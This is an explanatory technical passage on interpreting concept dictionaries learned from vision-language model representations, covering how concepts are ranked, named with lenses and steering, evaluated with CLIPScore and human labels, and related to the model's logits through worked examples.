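Normalisation also makes it harder to compare images. If each image's activations are divided by the largest among them, the top concept always scores 1, whether its original activation was 0.1 or 5. Comparing how active "long hair" is in two photographs requires the original activations.

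Even the original activations are comparable across concepts only if the concept vectors have equal lengths. Suppose that without a penalty, "long hair" has an activation of 2 and "ball" has 1.2. Halving the length of the "ball" vector would double its activation to 2.4 and rank it first, although its contribution to Uv, the activation times the vector, would stay the same. The semi-NMF dictionary avoids this problem because every concept vector in use has length 1. For a dictionary with unequal lengths, multiplying each activation by the length of its vector gives a fairer ranking.

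### What "largest magnitude" means for other dictionaries

Parekh and colleagues define the most active concepts as those whose activations have the largest absolute values. For semi-NMF, these are the concepts with the largest activations, since none are negative. They use the same definition for the other dictionaries they test, where it has a different meaning.

In PCA, the concept vectors are at right angles and there is no penalty, so each activation is a dot product. PCA normally subtracts the average representation first, so the activations describe how an image differs from the average "dog" image. A large negative activation also counts as strong. If "brown" had an activation of −2 and no other activation exceeded 1.5 in absolute value, "brown" would top the list even though the image's representation points away from it. The words for a concept come from the positive direction of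 its vector, so they would describe the wrong direction.

Concepts often have no opposite for a negative activation to represent. "Day" has "night", as Bhalla and colleagues point out, but "tiger" has no such counterpart. They also found that even words with opposite meanings don't have opposite vectors in CLIP. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, because reversing both the vector and its activations leaves the sum unchanged.

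With K-means, the one active concept always has an activation of 1, so the activation doesn't measure how well the concept fits the image. An image at the centre of its group gets the same value as one that is almost as close to another group. For comparison with the other methods, Parekh and colleagues still show three concepts, chosen as the three nearest centres and ranked by distance.

Most sparse autoencoders also produce non-negative activations, but they compute them with an encoder instead of solving a problem for each image. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) apply the TopK rule to every language-model autoencoder they test, including any trained with a different rule. Whoever analyses the model can therefore choose the number of active concepts, much as they can choose r.

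The simplest encoder takes the dot product of each concept vector with z. The table shows the results of this encoder and several other methods on the example vector.

| Method | Brown | Long hair | Ball | Residual (share of squared length) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection with λ = 1 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.70 | 8.8% |
| Projection without a penalty | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0% |
| Dot products minus 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.70 | 9.5% |
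| Two largest dot products | 1.40 | 2.12 | 0 | 51% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two concepts | 0 | 2.12 | 1.20 | 0.4% |

Keeping the two largest dot products selects "brown" and drops "ball", the reverse of what the projection does. It also counts the overlap between "brown" and "long hair" twice, which is one reason so much of the vector is left over. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by choosing one concept at a time. It starts with "long hair", subtracts its contribution from the vector, and then chooses the concept that best matches what remains. After the subtraction, the dot product for "brown" has fallen from 1.4 to 0.13, so the method chooses "ball".

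A trained encoder should do better than plain dot products because it learns its own matrix, which can differ from the concept vectors and compensate for overlaps that are common in the training data. In the example, a suitable matrix would recover (0.2, 2, 1.2) exactly. But when a dictionary has more concepts than the vectors have dimensions, no single matrix can undo every overlap. The encoder also applies the same formula to every vector without checking the result, so it may not find the best activations for a particular image.

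The usual reason not to solve for the activations is speed, although solving for them may be more practical at scale than people assume. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab revived KSVD, a 20-year-old algorithm that alternates between assigning concept vectors to each sample and updating the vectors. With minor modifications, it handled millions of samples with thousands of dimensions and matched sparse autoencoders on various benchmarks. For a dictionary of 20 concepts and a single photograph, solving for the activations takes far less time than running the vision-language model, so speed hardly matters.

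## How do the concepts in the list get their names?

People name each concept by looking at its example images and words, which Parekh and colleagues call its grounding, and choosing a label such as "long hair". The algorithm that learns the concept vectors doesn't name them.

### Example images and words

The example images are the five "dog" photographs, out of 3,693, for which the concept has the largest absolute activations. If all five show shaggy dogs, "long hair" is a reasonable name.

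Five photographs are about 0.1% of the set, so they show the concept only at its strongest. A new photograph might activate the concept half as much, and the examples don't show what that looks like. The five photographs may also have several things in common. If the shaggy dogs were all lying on sofas, you couldn't tell from the images alone whether the concept is about hair or furniture.

The words help with this. They come from multiplying the concept vector u by the unembedding matrix W:

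scores = Wu

Each token's score is the dot product of u with that token's row of W. Parekh and colleagues take the 15 highest-scoring tokens and keep those that are English words of at least three letters, leaving out very common words such as "the". Their figures show up to five of the remaining words for each concept.

At layer 31, apart from the rescaling before the unembedding, a token's score is how much its logit would rise if the concept's activation rose by 1. The words are therefore tokens that the concept makes the model more likely to write where it wrote "dog". This is close to a description of the concept, but not quite the same.

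The filter removes word fragments and punctuation, which would mean little to a reader, but it also hides how many there were. In a figure, a concept with 14 clear words among its top 15 tokens looks much the same as one with 5 words and 10 fragments, although the evidence for the second concept's name is weaker.

### Where in the image is the concept?

For LLaVA, Parekh and colleagues add a saliency map, a heat map for a single concept. They take the dot product of the concept vector with the vector of each of the 576 visual tokens at the same layer, arrange the results by position and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't work for DePALM's compressed visual tokens.

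A map like this could show whether "long hair" is strong on the dog's coat or on the sofa. But it shows where the visual tokens' vectors resemble the concept, which may not be where the model got the information. Parekh and colleagues learned the concept from text positions, and by layer 31 attention has mixed information between the visual tokens many times. They present maps for two "dog" concepts as illustrations but do not test their accuracy, and they list better localisation as future work.

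### How specific are the "dog" concepts?

A name is useful only if the concept is active mainly on images that fit the name. Parekh and colleagues checked this for four of the "dog" concepts. They marked by hand which of 160 test images showed a hot dog, a black dog, a brown or orange dog, or a bulldog. For each concept, they then took the test images where its activation was more than half its maximum and calculated the share that fitted the name.

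| Concept | Share of strongly activating images that fit the name |
| --- | --- |
| Hot dog | 100% |
| Black dog | 93.3% |
| Brown or orange dog | 76% |
| Bulldog | 50% |

The "bulldog" concept was also active for toy and stuffed dogs, and the "brown" concept was sometimes active for dark dogs of other colours. Parekh and colleagues suggest that common or distinctive properties get their own vectors, while rarer properties are more likely to share one.

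This preliminary study covered only four of 20 concepts, which the researchers chose because they already knew what the vectors seemed to represent. It measured only false alarms, so a concept that was strongly active for one black dog and missed all the others would still score 100%. It also left out activations below half of the maximum, which can easily be among the top three for a particular image.

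The results show how a correct activation can mislead when the concept's label is too narrow. Suppose the model writes "dog" about a photograph of a stuffed toy, and the most active concept is "bulldog". The activation is correct, because the vector also responds to toy dogs, but a reader will probably conclude that the model mistook the toy for a bulldog. A better dictionary fit or a different penalty would not fix this, because the error is in the label. The label "bulldog or toy dog" would be accurate, though vague.

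Careful readers could have caught this one because the concept's example images included toy dogs. But nothing in the images or words for "brown" indicated that dark dogs would also activate that concept.

### Why the words fail in earlier layers

Parekh and colleagues tested layer by layer how well the words for concepts fit the example images, using a CLIP-based rating called CLIPScore. The words began to fit better than random words only in the deeper layers. The example images were less affected, since different concepts picked out visibly different groups of photographs even in early layers. The vectors there already separated the images in a meaningful way, but translating them into words failed.

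Researchers call this kind of translation the logit lens. It treats a vector from any layer as if it came from the last one, but the remaining layers would normally change the vector before the unembedding. Suppose vectors have two dimensions, and the unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0) for "street" and (0, 1) for "fluffy". If layer 10 represents long hair as (1, 0) and the later layers turn this into (0, 1), the model ends up more likely to write "fluffy". The logit lens skips the later layers, so it gives "street" a score of 1 and "fluffy" a score of 0.

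*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) documents the mismatch in language models. The statistics of the internal vectors drift from layer to layer and often change sharply at the last one. Later layers may also add vectors whose average is far from zero, which the logit lens leaves out. As a result, the logit lens's predictions are systematically biased toward the wrong tokens, by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The paper's tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that brings the readout closer to the model's final prediction.

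Parekh and colleagues suggested using the tuned lens to get better words for the concepts. Later work makes this look less promising, because a readout trained to predict the output may describe the vector less well. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the model's eventual answer. In the early layers, nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from a term that is the same for every input.

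### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, avoid the unembedding matrix altogether. They reason that an internal vector is best compared with other internal vectors, specifically those that the language model produces when it reads text. Their method, LatentLens, works as follows:

1. Run about 3 million short image descriptions from the Visual Genome dataset through the language model.
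2. Store the vectors of the words at eight different layers, with up to 20 examples of each token per layer.
3. Take the vector of a visual token and find the stored vectors that point in the most similar directions.
4. Return the matching words together with the descriptions they came from.

For a patch showing part of a church tower, one match is the word "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks. The phrase gives more detail than a single token could. The method can also rejoin words that the model splits into tokens, such as "belfry", which the model processes as "b", "elf" and "ry".

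Krojer and colleagues compared three methods on 15 vision-language models. For each image patch, GPT-5 judged whether at least one of a method's top five words was related to the image. By this standard, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a method that compares visual tokens with the model's input embeddings. The tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens here.

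The standard is generous, since one related word out of five is enough, and that word may refer to a broader idea or to something elsewhere in the picture. But the same standard applied to all three methods, so it doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5's verdicts matched the researchers' in 84% of 1,020 cases. Results also varied between models, with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaging between 55% and 62% and two larger models reaching only 33% to 35%.

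One example shows a different weakness of the logit lens. For a patch containing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". The unembedding matrix is meant to predict the next token, so the logit lens can return a word that plausibly follows what the vector represents instead of one that describes it. The words for a "dog" concept carry a similar risk, although that concept's vector comes from a position where the model does predict its next word.

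LatentLens's names depend on the text collection. Visual Genome mostly describes objects, which may partly explain why nearly half of the matches are nouns, and it covers subjects such as scientific images poorly. The collection does not need to be huge. In a test on three models, 67% of the tokens were interpretable with 1% of the collection, compared with 72% with all of it.

Krojer and colleagues named complete visual-token vectors, not concept vectors from a dictionary. The same search would also run on a concept vector, since it has the same number of dimensions as the stored vectors. But a concept vector is one component of a state, while the stored vectors are complete states, so the closest matches might be less informative.

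### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues keep the unembedding matrix but account for the layers in between. Their Jacobian lens asks how a small change to an intermediate vector would change the vectors at the last layer. The table of these effects, one for each pair of an input number and an output number, is the Jacobian matrix. It differs from one text to another, so they average it over a thousand texts, over the positions in each text, and over the current and all later positions where the change could have an effect. This gives one matrix J for each layer, and the scores for a vector h are

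scores = WJh

apart from the usual rescaling. With J equal to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the example with two dimensions, J would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "fluffy" would correctly get the higher score.

Since the average includes later positions, a word can score highly if the vector makes the model more likely to use it at some point, even if not as the next word. This could give better concept names than next-token scores, because a model that has represented long hair may mention it several words later or only when asked.

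Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, the model had to work out the intermediate step "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" until more than halfway through the model, and the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through. The Jacobian lens also found intermediate concepts more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts where those concepts were known.

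All three methods agree in the last few layers, where they show the token the model is about to write. Parekh and colleagues take their vectors from these layers. If OPT-6.7B behaves like Claude in this respect, the Jacobian lens would change few of the names in a layer-31 dictionary. Its main benefit would be to make dictionaries from earlier layers readable.

#### A dictionary that comes with names

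Each row of WJ is itself a direction in the space of the intermediate vectors, and it belongs to one token. Gurnee and colleagues use these directions as a dictionary:

h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ

The w's are the directions for k different tokens, and the a's are weights of zero or more. This has the same form as the concept explanation for "dog", but every direction already has a word attached, as in SpLiCE. It also gives less repetitive lists than taking the highest-scoring tokens, which tend to include several near-synonyms.

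In the middle layers, about 25 word directions were typically active at once. These directions come with ready-made names, but together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's vectors beyond what random directions explained, so most of the vector remains unnamed.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation by showing that the averaging favours directions whose effect on the last layer is large, steady over later positions, and similar in different contexts. These properties don't depend on how much of the variance a direction explains, and the paper proves that a favoured direction can explain almost none of it or almost all of it. A detail that affects the output only in certain contexts would tend to disappear in the average, even if it is a large part of the vector for one photograph.

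The lens can also name directions from other sources. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this in two ways, by writing a direction as a sparse sum of word directions and by listing the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Either method would work for a concept vector from an intermediate layer. The lowest-scoring tokens could also be useful because they show what the concept makes the model less likely to write.

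A name still has to be a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two words that the reader has to combine, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate, so "black", "white" and "dog" could describe one spotted dog or two dogs of different colours. The output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in later layers some words make no sense to the researchers.

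Researchers have adapted the idea to vision-language models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), image patches that show a dog decode to "dog" from layer 12 of a 743-billion-parameter model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the lens to the visual encoder. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) estimates a separate matrix for each question about the image.

### Naming a concept by its strongest examples

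Concepts can be named with words from the unembedding matrix only inside the language model. For visual encoders, and for dictionaries with thousands of concepts, the usual approach is to have another model name each concept from the images that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for instance, gives GPT-5.5 the top 25 images for a concept and asks for a short description of what they share. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses words instead of images. Its model processes both images and text, so each concept can be named after the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of about 99,000.

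Top examples show what tends to be present when a concept is active, which can differ from what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studied this difference in a CLIP encoder by tracing each strong activation back through the network to the parts of the image that produced it. In one image, the activation of a concept the paper calls "despair" came from spilled pills, and the concept was active only when there was also a frowning face. It was most active on a patch of bare floor elsewhere in the picture, so someone who looked at that patch would have named the concept after the floor.

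To check the tracing, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original one at a time. The activation recovered faster when they first added the patches the tracing had ranked highest, rather than the most active ones. They also inspected 100 concepts per layer by hand. Mismatches between the most active patches and the actual source were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22.

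This is a reason to be cautious about LLaVA's saliency maps, which also show where a concept is strong rather than where it came from. LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP, and the visual tokens it produces pass through 31 more layers of attention before Parekh and colleagues compute the map.

### Naming a concept by switching it on

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, reverse the procedure. They give a vision-language model a plain white image, add a concept vector to the visual encoder's internal state at every position (called steering), and ask the model what it sees. Because the image is empty, whatever the model describes should come from the added vector. They tried this with dictionaries of 8,192 concepts for the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B.

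In one case, the top images produced a name about a bird on a branch with blossoms, but under steering the model described a tangle of thin branches with small, dark berries. The concept was probably about branches, and birds were in the photographs because they sit on branches. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 concepts where the two methods differed most in how well the names matched the active regions. For InternVL3, 125 of them had a background name under steering but an animal name from top images with the active areas highlighted. Hiding everything outside the active areas reduced this to 19. Because these concepts were selected for disagreement, the figures don't show how common the problem is overall.

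However, steering alone was less accurate. To test the names, Ferrando and colleagues used an image generator to make a picture of each one, then measured how often the picture activated the concept more than a random photograph did. A meaningless name would score about 0.5.

| Basis for the name | Gemma 3 | InternVL3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top images, active areas highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
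| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Steering while showing the top images | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The combination was best for both models, though it still produced many of the mistaken animal names. Steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, so larger models may narrow the gap.

Steering would add little for the "dog" concepts at layer 31. No layers are left to process the added vector, so it would mainly raise the logits of the tokens that score highest in Wu, which are the words Parekh and colleagues already show. In an earlier layer, steering could provide a separate check on a name. Ferrando and colleagues found that names from top images were generally more accurate when the model gave a similar description under steering, so a mismatch could show which names most need checking.

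## Do the listed concepts match what the image shows?

For a new photograph, the words for the most active concept usually fit the image better than random words do, but worse than a human caption. Parekh and colleagues tested this on COCO images they had not used to learn the dictionaries, with 161 images for "dog", 91 for "bus", and 44 to 167 for each of six other words. They scored how well the words for each image's most active concept matched the image.

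### CLIPScore, BERTScore and overlap

The main measure is CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to turn an image and a text into vectors and compares their directions. The standard formula is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(0, cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here the text is a comma-separated list of up to ten of the concept's words.

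BERTScore compares two texts, here the concept's words and the captions people wrote for the image. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context, and the score reflects how closely each token matches the most similar one in the other text. A bare list of words gives little context, and Parekh and colleagues found the scores for such lists unreliable. They therefore had another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, write three phrases using the words, and kept the best match between a phrase and a caption. From "brown, black, large, fluffy, cat", LLaMA produced a phrase about a cat asleep on a brown couch. LLaMA added the couch, so the score partly depends on details unrelated to the concept.

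The overlap score measures how much the concepts in a dictionary repeat each other. For two concepts with word lists A and B, it is the share of the words in A that also appear in B. The dictionary's score is the average over all pairs, in both directions. A score of 0 means no two concepts share a word, and 1 means all the lists contain the same words. Only identical words count, so "puppy" and "puppies" would not count as a match.

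### What Parekh and colleagues compared

The comparison includes dictionaries from semi-NMF, K-means and PCA, and four reference points:

- **Random words** keeps the semi-NMF concepts but replaces each one's words with the same number of unrelated English words.
- **Noise images** learns a semi-NMF dictionary in the usual way, but from images of random noise.
- **Simple** skips the learning. It uses the longest vectors among the training representations as its concepts, and assigns each new image to the closest one.
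- **Human captions** replaces the concept's words with the image's real captions, to estimate the best achievable score.

These are the results for DePALM. The 30 other nouns are additional COCO words, and their scores are averages.

| Source of the words | CLIPScore, "dog" | CLIPScore, "bus" | CLIPScore, 30 other nouns | Overlap, "dog" | Overlap, 30 other nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
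| Random words | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.516 | – | – |
| Noise images | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.521 | – | – |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| Simple | 0.546 | 0.667 | 0.626 | 0.371 | 0.443 |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.645 | 0.637 | 0.501 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.634 | 0.631 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| Human captions | 0.783 | 0.736 | 0.763 | – | – |

Random words already score about 0.5, so 0.610 is an improvement of only about 0.11. Semi-NMF closes about a third of the gap between random words and human captions for "dog", and a little under half for the 30 other nouns. It can't reasonably be expected to close the whole gap, because a caption describes the whole scene, while a concept such as "long hair" describes one aspect of it.

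CLIPScore does not clearly separate semi-NMF, K-means and Simple. Among the eight words with individual results, K-means scored highest for four, semi-NMF for three and Simple for one. Parekh and colleagues tested each word separately and found that semi-NMF differed significantly from K-means for only two, scoring higher on "cat" and lower on "cake". It differed significantly from Simple for three, scoring higher on "dog" and "cat" and lower on "bus". It beat random words, noise images and PCA for all eight. The tests treated the scores for two methods as independent samples, although both methods were scored on the same images. A paired test, which compares the methods image by image, might have detected smaller differences.

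The BERTScore results are harder to trust. The scores for "dog" look sensible, at 0.201 for random words, 0.405 for semi-NMF and 0.511 for captions. But for "cake", the dictionary learned from noise images scored 0.366 and semi-NMF scored 0.334, a statistically significant difference. A dictionary learned without any pictures of cakes should not describe them better than one learned from 1,733 photographs.

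### Other models and image encoders

The results for LLaVA were similar. For "dog", semi-NMF had a CLIPScore of 0.595, against 0.567 for Simple and 0.537 for random words. Simple scored higher for "bus", and the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other for "train" and "cat". Overlap ranged from 0.087 to 0.166 for semi-NMF and from 0.382 to 0.554 for K-means.

Using CLIPScore to evaluate DePALM could be circular, since DePALM's image encoder is also a version of CLIP. Parekh and colleagues therefore tested two DePALM models with other encoders, one trained to classify ImageNet pictures and the other to fill in hidden parts of images. The scores for "dog" were 0.611 and 0.602, almost the same as with CLIP, and the largest change for any of the four words was a drop of about 0.03 for "train". Many of the concepts were also similar, which suggests that the language model plays a large part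 in forming them.

This makes it unlikely that the scores are high only because the model and the measure share an encoder. But the scores still come from CLIP, so they include any errors it makes in matching words to images.

### More varied concepts, not better matches

The clearest advantage of semi-NMF is that its concepts are more varied. Their words fit the images about as well as those from K-means or Simple, but the concepts have far fewer words in common. With K-means, two "dog" concepts share about half their words on average, so a list of three would be repetitive.

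This follows from how the methods work. A K-means concept is the average of many complete "dog" states, and a Simple concept is one such state. Both contain everything that makes the model write "dog", so their words tend to be general words about dogs. Semi-NMF can spread a state over several concepts, so a vector can represent something narrower. PCA concepts overlap even less, but their words fit the images much worse.

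General words also score well on CLIPScore. The model wrote "dog" about every image in the "dog" test, so a word like "puppy" would suit most of them. A dictionary of 20 nearly identical concepts could get a good score even if the choice among them were arbitrary. A useful control would be to score each image with the words of a different concept from the same dictionary. If the score barely fell, choosing concepts by their activations would add little. Parekh and colleagues did not include this control, but they did a small study of how specific four "dog" concepts are, which addresses a similar question.

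The scores also cover only the most active concept, so they don't measure how well the other two concepts on a reader's list match the image.

Even a perfect match with the image would not show that the list describes the model. Human captions have the highest CLIPScore in the table, yet they contain no information about what happened inside DePALM. An accurate list can also match the image badly. If a model mistakes a sheep for a dog, an accurate list of its internal concepts might include "fluffy dog", which would lower the list's CLIPScore.

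### Matching concepts to human labels

Labels for individual features of an image allow a more precise test than captions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO images labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained sparse autoencoders on whole-image vectors from the encoders CLIP and DINOv2. They then looked for concepts active on the same images that people had given a particular label.

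They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of active images that have the label) with recall (the share of labelled images where the concept is active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 80 birds have striped breasts, and a concept is active for 50 birds, 40 of them striped. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

An autoencoder can also split one attribute over several concepts, so Klotz and colleagues built groups of up to three. They picked the concept that best matched the label, set aside the images it covered, and looked for another concept to match the rest, stopping when F1 no longer improved. A group counted as active if any of its concepts was active. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single concepts did, but on the bird images they did much worse than a classifier trained directly on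 the labels. The encoder's vectors therefore contained attribute information that the concepts did not isolate.

Some mismatches came from the labels, but others showed that a concept was broader than its apparent meaning. The concept that best matched "sports ball" was most active on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The concepts for "orange upperparts" also responded to birds that were orange underneath. For the rare label "purple underparts", none of the four images with the strongest activation showed a bird with purple underparts.

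Klotz and colleagues edited images to separate a feature from whatever usually appears with it. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as making a plain breast spotted, or removed one kind of object from a COCO scene. After checks, 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of COCO images remained. A feature's concepts should switch on when it is added and off when it is removed. For example, a tennis concept would fail this test if it stayed active after the generator removed the ball.

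On the bird images, autoencoders that matched the labels better generally responded better to the edits. On COCO, the two were almost unrelated when groups of concepts were matched to the labels, and negatively related when single concepts were. So a good match across a collection of photographs doesn't guarantee that a concept tracks the feature itself. This is also a reason to be cautious about CLIPScore, which uses only unedited photographs.

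The edits also switched concept groups on or off for attributes that were supposed to stay the same, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but the rate for birds is about one in five. Imperfect edits may explain some of these changes, since about 10% of the bird pairs that passed the automatic filter failed a manual check.

### Can a description predict where a concept is active?

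Another test is to describe a concept in words and see whether the description predicts its activations on new images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method from research on language models. They applied it to sparse autoencoders for three image encoders and three datasets:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have LLaVA describe every square.
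2. Show a language model the descriptions and the concept's activations for five images where it is strong, and ask what the concept represents.
3. Give the model its own answer and the descriptions of ten new images, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Ask it to predict the activation in every square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Across 27 combinations of encoder, dataset and autoencoder, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The autoencoders' reconstructions all explained at least 89% of the variance in the encoder's vectors, but this accuracy did not make the concepts easy to describe.

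The scores reflect something about the concepts, because in one setup the average fell from 0.35 to −0.01 when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions of the squares. But a low score does not necessarily mean a concept is meaningless, because LLaVA may have left out the relevant detail.

Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the task to people, using two concepts that seemed to represent branches and water. They excluded participants with missing or very vague answers, which left 16. The participants averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the language model averaged 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, human and model scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This suggests that the automatic score roughly follows human judgement, but the evidence is limited to two easily recognised concepts.

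The study also compared this score with other common measures. The score was not strongly correlated with how similar the images that most strongly activate a concept are to each other, and most other pairs of measures also did not agree as expected. A dictionary that does well on one measure, such as CLIPScore, may therefore do poorly on another.

### How well do random dictionaries do?

If a random dictionary scores nearly as well as a learned one, the score is weak evidence that learning found anything meaningful. Klotz and colleagues therefore also tested untrained autoencoders. Without training, their label-matching score fell clearly, and the score for responding to edits dropped almost to zero. But an existing measure of whether each concept has a single meaning hardly changed, and another, which compares how images are arranged before and after encoding, was higher.

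*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder comparison in which only part of the autoencoder was random. In one version, the concept vectors stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned when to activate them. In another, the vectors could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version fixed the encoder's weights instead.

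Most of the experiments used language models. In one test of how understandable the concepts were, GPT-4o-mini described each concept from its strongest examples, then used the description to judge whether the concept was active in other texts. These judgements were 90% accurate for fully trained autoencoders and 87% accurate for the partly random ones. Another test used a single concept to identify a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. Accuracy was 72% with full training and 69% with random components, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap was small, but full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons.

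Under the limit of 0.8, a vector of length 1 can still have a component of length 0.6 in a direction learned in training, so the strong results for that version don't show that purely random directions work equally well. The version with completely fixed vectors is a stricter test. It explained much less of the variance (57%, compared with 85% for full training, in one setup), but it did almost as well at identifying properties of texts.

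For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders for CLIP with versions that had random weights only by eye, without scores. Some trained concepts in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that training matters for visual concepts, but their untrained autoencoders were entirely random, so the results do not show whether a partly random one would also match the labels.

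The "dog" explanations are partly protected from this problem because their words come directly from the concept vectors. A random vector would produce mostly unrelated words, so its CLIPScore would be low. Simple is a tougher comparison because its vectors are real "dog" states, not learned ones. Semi-NMF rarely beat its CLIPScore by a significant margin.

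## Do the strongest concepts cause the prediction?

The strongest concepts do not necessarily cause the prediction, because a concept can make up a large part of the model's state and still have little effect on the next word. Parekh and colleagues set out to interpret the state, not the output. They write that explaining the output would also require estimating how important each concept is to the prediction, which they leave to others.

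Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image classifier. When the classifier is given a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn, its internal values may represent grass strongly, but it may not need the grass to recognise the breed.

### From activation to contribution

Let w be the unembedding matrix's row for "dog". If we ignore the rescaling before the unembedding, the logit of "dog" is w · z. Since z is a weighted sum of concept vectors plus the residual, the logit splits up in the same way:

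w · z = v₁(w · u₁) + … + v₂₀(w · u₂₀) + w · (z − Uv)

Each concept's term is its contribution, the product of its activation and w · u, the effect of its direction on the logit. The last term is the residual's contribution. Calculating contributions takes almost no extra computation, because Parekh and colleagues already compute w · u, the concept's score for "dog", when they look for the concept's words.

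In the invented example with three concepts, the representation was z = (1.4, 1.6, 1.2), and "long hair" was the most active concept. Suppose w = (0.5, −0.25, 2).

| Part of the representation | Activation | Effect on the logit per unit | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long hair | 1.62 | 0.1 | 0.162 |
| Ball | 0.70 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Brown | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Residual | – | – | 1.138 |
| Total | – | – | 2.7 |

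The two active concepts reverse order when ranked by contribution instead of activation. "Long hair" supplies only 6% of the logit, while "ball" supplies 52%. A reader who saw only the activations would probably think the model wrote "dog" because of the long hair. The contributions suggest that the model relies heavily on the ball, which could lead to mistakes on photographs of balls without dogs.

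The residual supplies the other 42% of the logit, although it makes up only 9% of the squared length of z. Squared length counts every direction equally, but the logit depends far more on some directions than on others. Most of the residual's contribution (1.0 out of 1.138) comes from the direction of "ball", because the penalty lowered that concept's activation from 1.2 to 0.7 and left the rest in the residual. Without the penalty, "ball" would contribute 2.4, "long hair" 0.2 and "brown" 0.1, so contributions also depend on how the activations were computed. Showing the residual's contribution next to the list would let readers see how much of the logit the concepts don't account for.

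In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that a good reconstruction can still leave out something important. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using images and written instructions. When they replaced the model's internal states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the success rate on simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder explained more than 95% of the variance. The autoencoder worked with an average over 50 positions, which removed the information the model needed to distinguish approaching an object from handling it.

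### Why "dog" and not "cat"?

A high logit for "dog" matters only in comparison with the logits of other tokens. If a concept raises all of them by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. For two tokens,

p("dog") / p("cat") = e^(logit of "dog" − logit of "cat")

To explain why the model predicted one word rather than another, we therefore need each concept's contribution to the difference between their logits. Suppose the row for "cat" in the unembedding matrix is (0, −0.5, 2).

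| Part of the representation | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "cat" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long hair | 0.162 | −0.648 | 0.81 |
| Ball | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Residual | 1.138 | 0.848 | 0.29 |
| Total | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The order reverses again. "Ball" raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two words. "Long hair" accounts for almost three quarters of the difference, which makes "dog" about three times as probable as "cat". Which concept matters most thus depends on the alternative word, and a list of concepts can't show this without naming that word.

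This calculation works for any pair of tokens, even with a dictionary learned only from "dog" images. With such a dictionary, however, the features that distinguish dogs from cats could be spread over many concepts or remain in the residual.

### How exact are contributions?

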